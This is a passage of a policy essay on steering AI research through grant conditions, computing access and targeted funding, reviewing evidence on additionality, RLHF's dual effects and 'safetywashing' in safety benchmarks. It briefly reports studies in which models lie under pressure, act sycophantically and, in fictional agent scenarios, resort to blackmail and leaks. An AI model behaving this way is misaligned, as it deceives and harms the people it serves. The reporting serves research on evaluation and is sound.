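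The study is good evidence about civilian agencies that use AI in their own fields, but weaker evidence about AI research. The data leave out NSF and NIH, probably because they post their notices elsewhere, and DARPA, because it belongs to the Defense Department. Bateyko and Levy also didn't count general terms, such as rules on handling data, unless a notice tied them to AI. They add that AI may play too small a part in some grants to justify extra oversight.

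The shortage of AI conditions on federal research grants was partly deliberate. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to manage the risks of the AI systems they used, but it exempted grants, although advocacy groups had asked it to include them. The Trump administration's 2025 replacement doesn't apply to grants either. However, under the same executive order on AI that led to the 2024 guidance, the Biden administration did require recipients of federal money for biology research to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders for dangerous sequences.

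### Bloomfield's case for restraint by grant

Legal scholars have mostly treated grants as a way to promote invention. Bloomfield argues that governments also use them to suppress research they consider harmful, and that this could help with new technologies such as generative AI. Funders employ experts, can write terms quickly and have the respect of researchers. NIH regulated recombinant DNA research without a mandate from Congress by changing the terms of its grants. Other bodies have also copied funders' rules. In 1966, NIH's parent department required ethics committees for the human research it funded. The Food and Drug Administration wrote a similar requirement into its rules in 1971, and Congress put one into law in 1974.

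The weaknesses he lists are serious. Funders can serve the researchers they are supposed to oversee, they have no authority over people who don't take their money, and few rules limit their discretion. He thinks NIH has been good at writing safety rules but poor at enforcing them. Where mistakes could be disastrous or are hard to spot, he wants lawmakers to give oversight to an agency more willing to punish. His argument therefore applies only in part to the most dangerous AI research, where by his own reasoning grant terms would be a stopgap.

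The recombinant DNA case also shows how the people who write a funding condition can narrow the range of risks it covers. The Asilomar organizers concentrated on laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. NIH's guidelines did the same, and its scientists were well equipped to prevent accidents. If AI researchers wrote the terms for AI grants, they might likewise concentrate on problems they already know how to measure.

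Bloomfield also argues that the Trump administration is using its discretion over funding to attack its enemies, which damages useful research and weakens the government's ability to restrain dangerous research. Safety conditions work largely because scientists accept that their purpose is safety. Once scientists suspect that officials choose conditions to punish a university, they have reason to resist the sensible ones too. Bloomfield would let NIH insist that the research it funds be ethical and effective, but not let it dictate a university's investments, student discipline or unrelated hiring. He judges a condition by whether a democratic process has approved it and whether it effectively serves a just end.

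NIH's biosafety rules are a hard case for his boundary because they apply to projects that NIH doesn't fund, yet are among its most useful conditions. They are easier to defend than a rule about investments because a virus that escapes from a privately funded laboratory can infect the researchers next door.

### What the law allows

The Supreme Court gives the federal government wide freedom to decide what it will pay for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it upheld a ban on abortion counseling in federally funded family-planning projects. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a requirement that groups funded to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may set conditions that define its own program but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. In cases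 about grants to states, the Court has also required conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the funding.

A requirement to test an AI model built with a grant would fall well within these limits. A rule that every AI laboratory at a university must run such tests, whoever funds the work, would be more open to challenge, though biosafety rules have worked this way for decades. A rule about what privately funded researchers at the university may publish would be the hardest to defend, because it would restrict speech outside the program.

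Researchers who lose a grant unlawfully may still struggle to get it back. In August 2025, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the Supreme Court let NIH terminate hundreds of grants while the case continued. Five justices reasoned that the grant claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes and mainly awards money. A different five-justice majority left in place a lower court's ruling against the guidance behind the terminations. Researchers may therefore have to challenge a policy in one court and seek their money in another. In September 2025, a federal judge in Boston ruled that the administration had unlawfully cut off more than $2 billion in research funding to Harvard, partly in retaliation for protected speech. The government appealed.

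Even an unlawful condition can change what researchers do, because a laboratory that waits a year for a court ruling may lose its staff in the meantime. OMB's proposed grant rule would give the government more power over grantees if it took effect. According to a *Science* editorial summarized in the blog post *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), the rule would let agencies end multiyear grants without due process.

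### Conditions on companies that take no grants

Grant conditions, pauses and bans give agencies little influence over frontier AI companies, whose own research budgets are so large that losing eligibility for NSF grants would matter little. AI funders also can't count on the prestige that led biotechnology firms to seek NIH's approval in the 1970s. NIH then had more expertise in molecular biology than any other part of the government, but much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies. A good test that agencies required in grants might still spread to companies or into law, as ethics committees did, though ethics committees took eight years to spread.

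Private funders could extend conditions to some research that takes no public money. In biology, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, led work on voluntary guidance for research funders (NTI, 2026). According to HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders*, the guidance encourages funders to write safety and security requirements into their funding agreements and to save effort by reviewing risks only after a proposal has passed its scientific evaluation. Foundations that pay for academic AI research could do the same, but investors in frontier companies would have much less reason to.

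Conditions on public money could do more in universities, particularly for AI models that design proteins or microbes. The 2026 pathogen policy covers plans to make dangerous microbes designed by computer. It excludes purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. The White House promised only an interagency group to monitor developments in that work. An agency that funds such a model could require its developers to test it before release, and could also require them to withhold its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) if it failed.

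Conditions on access to restricted data can reach companies that have never applied for a grant, because any company that wants the data has to accept them. NIH controls access to much of the human genetic data it has paid for, and since early 2025 users have had to certify that they know of no significant potential for their research to harm national security. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) apply similar thinking to pathogen data in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, on the ground that training data is essential to making a capable model. Access restrictions can't work for the many virus sequences that anyone can already download, so they would matter most for data that nobody has yet collected.

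Access to computing power probably gives the government its strongest influence over academic AI research. Few university groups can afford to train a large model, and many depend on machines that the government owns or pays for. NSF's National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers computing time, data and models. The Department of Energy generally lets researchers use its facilities, including its supercomputers, for free if they intend to publish their results, and charges them the full cost if they want to keep the results secret.

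Terms for using government computers have practical advantages over grant terms. An agency can revise them each time it allocates hours, so it doesn't have to foresee every problem before a five-year award begins. Its staff can see how many processors a job uses and can stop the job. The terms also bind everyone who uses the machine, including people whose salaries come from a company or foundation. They should be easier to defend in court than institution-wide rules, because the government would be deciding what people may do with its own equipment.

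Frontier companies, however, have far more computing power than the government can lend, and a university group with a generous private donor can rent computing power commercially. Terms that banned all risky training would also stop some safety research, since researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people to test whether they can detect and correct the deception. An agency would need a way to approve such experiments individually, perhaps through local committees like those NIH created for recombinant DNA.

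## How far money changes what researchers study

An agency that wants more research on a topic usually publishes a call for proposals. The call's effect depends on what the winners would have studied without it. Premise 2, that funders' choices change what researchers study, can therefore fail even when an agency spends every dollar on the topic it advertised.

### What a $10 million call buys

Additionality is the research that would not have happened without a grant. It can be much less than the research the grant pays for, partly because researchers can relabel work they had already planned. For example, a robotics group that planned to study why its robot drops things might describe those experiments as interpretability research.

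Suppose an agency offers $10 million for research on interpretability. The amounts below are invented.

| What happens | Cost to the agency | New interpretability research |
|---|---|---|
| Some groups win grants for interpretability work that another funder would have paid for | $4 million | $0 |
| Some groups relabel other work | $3 million | $0 |
| Some groups take up interpretability because of the call | $3 million | $3 million |
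| A company cancels its own project because universities now cover the subject | $0 | −$0.5 million |
| Total | $10 million | $2.5 million |

The agency has bought $2.5 million of new interpretability research, a quarter of the amount its press release implies. The rest may still have led to extra research, because the other funder can now spend its $4 million on something else, and some of the relabelled projects might never have found money without the call. The total increase may therefore be nearly $10 million, but much of it is on topics the agency did not choose. Governance by funding depends on changing the direction of research, so $2.5 million is the relevant figure here.

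Nobody can observe what a funded researcher would have done without the grant. Researchers who study funding therefore have to use substitutes, each of which can mislead in a different way. These include rejected applicants, a similar field that kept its money, and the same person's earlier papers.

### The price of a new topic

Most NIH grants support projects that scientists think up themselves, but the agency also publishes requests for applications on particular diseases, populations or methods. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics. His data covered 453 requests from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million each. He measured how closely each request matched a scientist's earlier work and then looked at who applied.

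The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists mostly applied when a funding request was already close to their own work. Being among the closest 1 percent of scientists had roughly 100 times the effect on whether they applied that being at the 80th percentile had. Offering more money also attracted applicants, but its effect was far smaller.

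The abstract of a working paper by Myers, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates how much money it takes to overcome this reluctance. To shift a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, which Myers calls "qualitatively small", a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply that the scientist started with about $330,000 a year. At this price, an agency with an extra $10 million a year could induce about ten scientists to make one such shift each.

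This suggests that a targeted call works mainly by attracting researchers whose work is already close to the topic. Some of them would have worked on it anyway, as in the first row of the example, and Myers's data on applications cannot show how many. Targeted calls may still be worth the extra cost, because Myers found that the scientists who pursued them tended to be more productive.

### Winners, losers and people who never applied

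One way to isolate the effect of the money is to compare applicants who won a targeted grant with those who lost. Mancuso and Broström (2026) did this in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* for calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, each of which named a type of research the foundation wanted to strengthen. They also matched the applicants with similar researchers in the same fields who had not applied, and measured how close everyone's research was to the call's topics before and after.

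Applicants moved toward the call's topics more than non-applicants did. However, applicants who won and those who lost did not differ significantly in how far they moved, which weakens the case that the grant itself changes the direction of research.

This result has at least two possible explanations. Writing a proposal takes months of reading and finding collaborators, and a researcher who has done this may pursue the idea even after a rejection. In that case, the call redirected more researchers than it funded, and its additionality could be larger than the share of winners who changed course. Alternatively, the applicants may have applied because they were already turning toward the topic, in which case the call had little effect. Matching researchers on their past work cannot fully rule this out, because two people with similar publications may have different plans. Part of the shift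 could also be relabelling, if applicants adopted the call's vocabulary in their later papers.

A British study, *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024), followed 10,475 grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. About 900 had won money for priorities set by a research council, and the others had proposed their own topics. Madsen and Nielsen assigned each paper to a topic based on the papers it cited and the papers that cited it, a measure that is harder to satisfy by changing vocabulary alone. They then matched the two groups on publication record, career length, discipline and grant size, among other things.

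Recipients of targeted grants changed topic slightly more than the others while the grant lasted, but both groups tended to return to their earlier interests afterward. An earlier version of the study, in Madsen's doctoral thesis *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (2021), measures the size of these changes by scoring the overlap between two sets of a researcher's papers from 0 (no shared topics) to 1 (the same mix of topics).

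| Papers compared, using about 4,000 narrow topics | Targeted grants, average score | Other grants, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during the grant | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Before and after the grant | 0.67 | 0.68 |

These averages were calculated before matching, so they do not isolate the effect of targeting. Still, researchers probably did not just relabel their existing work, since papers from the targeted grants cited, and were cited by, somewhat different work. But the agency seems to have shifted the researchers' attention for only a few years. The study also had no group without grants, so it cannot show whether the targeted recipients would have done the same work with other money.

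Researchers report more pressure than these numbers suggest. In *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, which compares two groups of biomedical researchers at one Danish university, scientists described considerable pressure to adapt their work as competition grew and money concentrated on specialties that interest private funders. The gap may exist because many of them change their proposals more than their research, or because the pressure affects who stays in science, which a study of successful grantees would miss.

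### What happened when federal money stopped

A funder can also change research by withdrawing money, and the best-documented case is human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but at the time scientists could obtain them only by destroying an embryo. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, with money from the company Geron because federal law ruled out public support. NIH began to invite proposals in 2000, but in August 2001 President Bush limited federal money to existing cell lines. Most of these were contaminated with mouse cells and had little value for therapy.

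In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) tried to estimate how American research would have developed without the restriction. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells from an NIH report and counted the later papers that cited them, separating American authors from foreign ones. They did the same for about fifty founding papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. That field also took off in the United States in 1998 and had spread abroad at a similar rate, but no government restricted it. If the American share fell in stem-cell research but held steady in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

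Furman and colleagues found that American stem-cell research fell 51 percent behind foreign research in 2001, relative to the trend in a comparison field. The gap grew to 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, then narrowed to an average of 29 percent between 2004 and 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

Rich universities recovered first. The top 25 American universities had almost fully recovered after 2003, and their shortfall over the whole period averaged about 33 percent, compared with 46 percent at other American institutions. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists who used both private and federal money had to keep a separate laboratory for each, which a wealthy university could afford. Other scientists worked with colleagues abroad, and papers with both American and foreign authors showed a shortfall only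 in 2001. State governments also promised money, but the first to hand out any was New Jersey, in December 2005, so state money could not have started the recovery.

The August policy came too late to explain most of the 2001 drop, because a paper usually takes six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put NIH's stem-cell proposals on hold. Researchers evidently reacted to what they expected funders to do, as well as to the money they had.

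The estimate also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues compared embryonic stem cells with other stem-cell research, they found an American decline only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor comparison because scientists can easily move between the two fields. But if American scientists had moved from embryonic cells to other kinds, the gap should have looked larger. The smaller gap may mean that the dispute discouraged all stem-cell research, or that something besides the policy was holding the Americans back. The result is a reason to treat 59 percent as the upper end of the policy's effect.

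The stem-cell case supports premise 2 because a federal decision considerably reduced one line of research for several years. It also shows that the effect fades when scientists want to do the work and someone else will fund it.

### Larger grants and longer grants

Funders often hope to change what researchers do by changing the size or length of a grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research funder, extended its awards from five years to seven so that scientists could take more risks. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this idea on 4,175 American professors. They offered each one a hypothetical grant of $100,000 to $2 million over two to ten years, with the amount and length set at random. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

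| Change | Share of professors choosing it |
|---|---|
| Expand current projects | 61 percent |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53 percent |
| Work faster | 36 percent |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33 percent |
| Make results more accurate or reliable | 17 percent |

The size and length of the grant made little difference to these choices. Changing either by a realistic 15 to 30 percent moved the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. If anything, larger grants led professors to expand current projects instead of starting new ones. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks. Doubling the length raised the share willing to take more risks by about 7 points more among tenured professors than among those without tenure, who may have to produce results before a long grant would help them. Neither size nor length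 affected how many chose accuracy.

The professors were predicting their own behavior, and only about 3 percent of those invited completed the survey, although they resembled the rest in funding and publications. They could also spend the imaginary money on any topic, so the experiment did not test calls for proposals on a specific topic. The main lesson for a funder is that the terms of a grant probably affect who applies more than what the winners do. On average, the professors would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year, so a program of long, small grants would attract an unusual group.

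### Does targeting narrow research?

If researchers pursue the topics funders name, targeted funding could concentrate research in a few fashionable areas. Madsen examined this in another chapter of his thesis, using grants from seven British research councils and 15 Danish funders between 2005 and 2017. He describes the sample as about 65,000 grants, though the British and Danish totals in his table add up to 59,820.

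Funding was highly concentrated by person and by topic. In Britain, a quarter of the grantees received 77 percent of the funding. More than 80 percent of the best-funded 5 percent of researchers worked on at least one of the best-funded topics, compared with 22 percent of the worst-funded 5 percent.

Madsen then ranked fields by how much money they received from targeted programs and, separately, from open competitions. The two rankings were very similar for whole disciplines, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.91 (1 would be an exact match). They were less similar for narrow topics. In Denmark the match was weakest in mathematics and computer science, where a topic one place higher in the targeted ranking was, on average, only a quarter of a place higher in the open one, compared with 0.59 of a place in biomedicine.

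Madsen suggests that targeted priorities spill over into open competitions and reduce the range of research. His data fit that explanation, but they fit others equally well. Officials and peer reviewers may find the same topics promising, or officials may choose priorities in fields that already have many good researchers. He also did not compare the system with what it would have looked like without targeting. The overlap in disciplines is better evidence about additionality, because when targeted programs support roughly the same disciplines as open competitions, some of their projects would quite likely have been funded anyway.

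The British study of grantees found no sign that targeting narrowed or broadened an individual's work. The range of topics each person covered was almost the same with either kind of grant. However, grants may help researchers who have already decided to leave their field. *Off the beaten path* reports no link between having a grant and entering a new field, but tentatively finds that, among academics who did enter one, those with a grant moved further from their old work.

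### Whether public money displaces private money

In the invented example, a company cancelled a project because universities had taken up the subject. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public research gives companies something to build on, so they spend more.

In biomedicine, the evidence favors crowding in, where public funding increases private research. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses differences in NIH funding that have little to do with a research area's promise. Committees score applications on many diseases together, but each NIH institute funds its own list until its money runs out, so a proposal can win money at one institute with a score that would have failed at another. The economists found that an extra $10 million for an area led to between two and three additional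 patents by drug and biotechnology companies, after allowing for work that companies might have moved from elsewhere. Many of the patents concerned diseases other than the one NIH had meant to study, so the money did more to increase innovation than to direct it.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied government research funding that goes to companies, using data on industries in wealthy countries and on individual French firms. Governments might favor industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is. To avoid this bias, the economists used changes in defense research spending, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 percent, privately funded research rose by roughly 5 percent.

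Both results are averages over many technologies. They show that public research often leads companies to do more research of their own, but they can't rule out that it displaces company research in a field where companies and universities compete for the same few experts.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies, including Mancuso and Broström's from 2026, measures the effect of AI grants separately, so conclusions about AI are inferences from other fields.

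| Measured elsewhere | Inference for AI | Why the inference could fail |
|---|---|---|
| NIH scientists seldom apply for grants far from their own work (Myers) | A call for alignment research will mostly attract people who already do something similar | Changing topic in machine learning rarely requires a new laboratory, so it may cost less than in biology |
| American stem-cell research recovered as private money arrived (Furman and colleagues) | Withdrawing federal money from a technique that companies want would barely slow it | A technique may still be too young to interest companies |
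| British grantees returned to their old topics after the grant (Madsen and Nielsen) | A short safety program may leave few people working on safety | Companies or foundations may pay them to continue |
| NIH and defense money led companies to do more research (Azoulay and colleagues; Moretti and colleagues) | Public safety research may lead companies to do more safety research | Companies may gain too little from safety research to build on it |

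The biggest difference between AI and the fields in these studies is the competition for researchers. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that almost 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. When experts are scarce, extra grant money can raise salaries. If a university uses a grant to match a company's offer, it keeps the professor, but the grant adds no research if the professor would have studied the same thing at the company. Matching the offer might still be worthwhile if the company would have kept the results secret or assigned the professor to work on a product.

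A federal purchase of chips would hardly displace frontier companies' research, because their research budgets are so much larger than the government's. But for an academic who could not otherwise run an experiment, access to a large computer makes new research possible. A grant that covers salaries but too little computing may push the same researcher toward small or old models, and the findings may not hold for the models people use.

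Increasing or cutting federal funding is therefore likely to have the least effect on research that companies already pursue eagerly. The stem-cell scientists had donors because many people wanted their work to succeed, and AI companies have investors for much the same reason. Safety research that would delay a product, or help a regulator find fault with it, has fewer backers, so a funder who drops it could do lasting damage with a small cut.

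### Where small sums could matter

Training may be the best use of a small budget. At an assumed $100,000 a year per student, $10 million would support twenty PhD students for five years. Myers's results show how expensive it is to get established scientists to change topics, but a student choosing a first topic has no earlier work to abandon. Funding students at this stage may influence their next thirty years of research and cost less than redirecting a professor for five years.

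Nobody has shown that this works for AI, and some evidence counts against the simple idea that younger researchers are more flexible. *Off the beaten path* found that academics became more likely to enter new fields with each rise in rank, perhaps because a failure does less harm to a senior career. Many of the students would also leave for companies. The university would lose them, but the public might still benefit, since someone trained in evaluation could test much more capable models at a company, though the funder would have no say in whether the company allowed it.

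Money can also make a topic respectable. A young researcher may avoid alignment if colleagues consider it speculative, and a call for proposals from NSF shows a hiring committee that the work can win grants. The Swedish results are consistent with this, because applicants moved toward the topic whether or not they won. The fall in American stem-cell research in 2001 is also consistent with it, because most of the change was in what scientists expected. If expectations matter that much, an agency could influence more people by promising a modest program for ten years than by spending the same amount in two. But this is a guess about how researchers would respond, and agencies that depend on yearly appropriations would struggle to make the promise credible.

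The case that public funding leads to additional research is strongest when nobody else would pay for the work. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), an overview of the economics of grants, argues that grants are probably better than patents, prizes or procurement contracts at supporting early, exploratory science. A patent rewards only those who can sell the result, and it is hard to sell a finding that a popular safety technique doesn't work. It is also hard to sell a repeat of another laboratory's experiment or the upkeep of a public set of test questions.

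Researchers are unlikely to do much to check whether published safety results hold up merely because they have more money. Few of the professors in Myers and Tham's survey chose accuracy, whatever the size or length of the grant. An agency that wants these checks would probably have to issue a call for proposals that asks for them specifically and funds nothing else.

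## Which AI research lowers risk and which raises it

A funder can change what researchers study without making anyone safer. Under premise 3, the research must also change the risks people later face, in a direction funders can foresee.

### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed that governments should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, an approach he called differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to advance ahead of biological weapons.

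He reached this view because he thought some people would evade bans. If a technology is profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories, somebody will probably build it. An imperfect ban on chemicals that destroy ozone may be good enough, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. Governments have more influence over how fast technologies develop, and in what order, than over whether they are developed at all.

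For this to work in AI, a funder must be able to sort research by its effect on risk, the order in which results arrive must matter, and the funder must be able to change that order.

It is hard to sort AI research into work that lowers risk and work that raises it because many advances help both attackers and defenders. Bostrom called such advances neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that find flaws in software. These systems help both the people who repair the flaws and the people who exploit them.

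There is a good argument that order matters, because safety researchers learn from the AI systems they have and use them as tools. If companies replace each generation twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to study and use it, so they know less by the time any given level of capability arrives. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this argument and adds that competition draws people and computing power away from safety research. Bostrom, however, wanted superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to come early. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that superintelligence could help them survive the dangers of other technologies. Someone who worries more about engineered viruses than about AI could therefore use his principle to argue for faster AI.

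A public funder can probably change the order in which protective and risky AI advances arrive only by speeding up protective work, because withholding grants would hardly slow the frontier companies.

### The net effect of one project

Many safety projects also make AI more capable, so a funder has to weigh the two effects. A simple expression for a project's net effect is

*N* = (*u* × *s*) − (*d* × *r*)

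Here *s* is the risk that the safety gain would remove if developers used it, *u* is the chance that they use it, *d* is the number of days by which the project brings dangerous capabilities forward, and *r* is the risk that each of those days adds. The project lowers risk if *N* is positive. Each quantity should include only what would not have happened without the grant.

The numbers below are invented. Risk is measured in chances in a million of a global catastrophe. In the starting case, the project's safety gain would remove 10 chances in a million if developers used it, and there is a 50 percent chance that they will. The project also brings dangerous capabilities forward by one day, which adds 2 chances in a million.

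| Assumption | Risk removed | Risk added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Developers have only a 10 percent chance of using the safety gain | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| The project brings capabilities forward by three days | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| A company would have made the same capability gain on the same day anyway | 5 | 0 | +5 |

The same safety finding lowers risk in two rows and raises it in the other two. A panel that judged only scientific quality would give all four projects the same score.

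Nobody knows the true value of *r*, and it could be negative if Bostrom's view of superintelligence is right. The expression is more useful for identifying where people disagree than for resolving their disagreement.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI model on people's judgments of what it does. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to language models. OpenAI's alignment team produced the best-known early application, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team began with GPT-3, a language model that often ignored what its users wanted.

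OpenAI researchers hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. They then adjusted GPT-3 so that its answers scored well with the second model. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

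The training made the model safer in some respects. On tasks that required it to use only the text supplied, it made things up in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when prompted to be respectful, though it was no less biased. But the training also brought a large gain in capability. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so a company could please its customers with a model less than a hundredth of the size.

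OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, and researchers have since argued about whether the alignment team did more harm than good. In the online discussion *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant guessed that ChatGPT had led to $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, mostly because of human feedback. Another replied that a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect, and guessed that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

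They nearly agreed on the amount of money, which would have been 2 to 5 percent of their estimate of all AI investment. They disagreed more about additionality, particularly whether chatbots would have sold without human feedback and whether another team would soon have developed the method. A third view was that if others would have developed the method anyway, the alignment team had not helped safety either. That goes too far, because a method that arrives a year early can do a year's worth of good as well as harm.

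These are guesses, some from people defending their own work. But a funder considering the method in 2017 could have foreseen that models which do what users want would be easier to sell, though the size of the effect was much harder to predict.

A model that reliably does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to hurt people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats it as an open empirical question whether a given alignment technique raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, and proposes that alignment papers briefly assess that risk. It also calls for research on preventing an AI takeover without giving anyone such fine control over a model's behavior. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use alignment methods, but opposes stopping the research because badly aligned models already harm people and more autonomous ones could do much more harm.

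### Fields that serve both ends

Interpretability, robustness and evaluation research can also serve both safety and commercial development. Researchers who work out what different parts of a model do might use this to detect deceptive outputs, or to remove the parts that do little and make the model cheaper to run. A driverless car that handles unusual road conditions is safer, and its maker can sell it in more cities. Regulators can use evaluations to find out whether a model can provide instructions for making a weapon, but companies mostly use public tests of programming skill to compete for higher scores.

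A funder therefore has to judge proposals by what the particular technique or test would change, rather than by the name of the field. It also has to ask whether companies would get the same result just by building a more capable model.

### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and several universities, tested whether chat models that rank high on capability also rank high on common safety tests. The researchers combined the results of 26 models on twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They used the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability and safety rankings. A correlation of 100 percent would mean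 that the two rankings were identical, and −100 percent that one was the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Its confidence matches how often it is right | 20.1% |
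| Human-written jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests despite attempts to trick it | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user favors | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity questions | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the tests in the top three rows look much like capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get higher scores and announce progress on safety. They called this safetywashing, and said that researchers have a similar incentive to describe capability work as safety work when applying for grants. A funder that counts projects with "safety" in the title would miss this relabelling.

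Verbal arguments can be a poor guide to how closely scores on a safety test track a model's general capability. People defend all research on adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attempts to make a model fail, in much the same terms. Yet scores on an older test built from deliberately tricky sentences had a correlation of 81.5 percent with capability, while scores on all three jailbreak tests correlated negatively with it.

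Still, a correlation across finished models can't show what a particular research project achieves. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across chat models, but a researcher can still use it to compare two ways of calibrating the same model. The correlations are more useful for judging whether public money would fund work that wouldn't happen otherwise. If a problem shrinks as models become more capable, companies will probably solve it for their own reasons, and public money would do more for problems that persist or get worse.

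### What later studies found

The models in that study are long out of date, but later work supports much of the result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and dropped eight tests that had technical problems or barely separated the models. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior followed capability more closely than they followed other tests of the same trait. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

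One widely used bias test includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. For example, the text says that John and Maria go to the gym, and the model is asked which of them is strong. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that scores on this test correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. This test is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model.

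Honesty is a clearer case of a problem that greater capability doesn't fix. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests separately whether a model knows a fact and whether it says what it believes under pressure. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated with the computing power used in training at 87.3 percent, but larger models still lied when pressed. None of the leading models tested was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases.

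Results are less consistent for safety tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these tests on up to 22 models. On one, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have outscored five real models, and whether the test tracked capability depended on the scoring method. Two of the tests showed a strong trade-off across seven models, but it disappeared with 18. In a separate set of fictional scenarios, more capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks. The correlation was moderate (−0.44) and the sample was small, so a funder shouldn't divide a budget based on one such number.

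Even a perfect test of behavior would leave out part of the risk, because a company can make a model better behaved and more dangerous at the same time. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people might judge GPT-5 less safe than the much older GPT-2 simply because GPT-5 can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot.

### How much computing power safety research should get

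A company that gives more computing power to safety research must take it from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economist's model in which a regulator divides a frontier company's computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator adjusts the shares over time to minimize the chance that people lose control of AI, but may not cut customers' services by more than a fixed amount or delay any capability milestone by more than 12 months.

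At any moment the danger is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × *e*^(−*S*)

*F* is the current level of capability and *v* is the speed at which it rises. The term *h* is the danger from each month spent at that level, and *k* is the danger from each step upward. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers by the same proportion. If *H* is the total danger over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Gan sets this chance at 75 percent when the company goes at full speed, so knowledge that halved the danger at every moment would lower it to 50 percent.

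Moving computing power from customers to safety research lowers risk whenever it produces useful knowledge. Moving it from capability research also gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but people live with each dangerous level for longer. This second move lowers risk only if the added knowledge and time outweigh the longer exposure. If nobody learned anything from the safety research, the move would raise risk.

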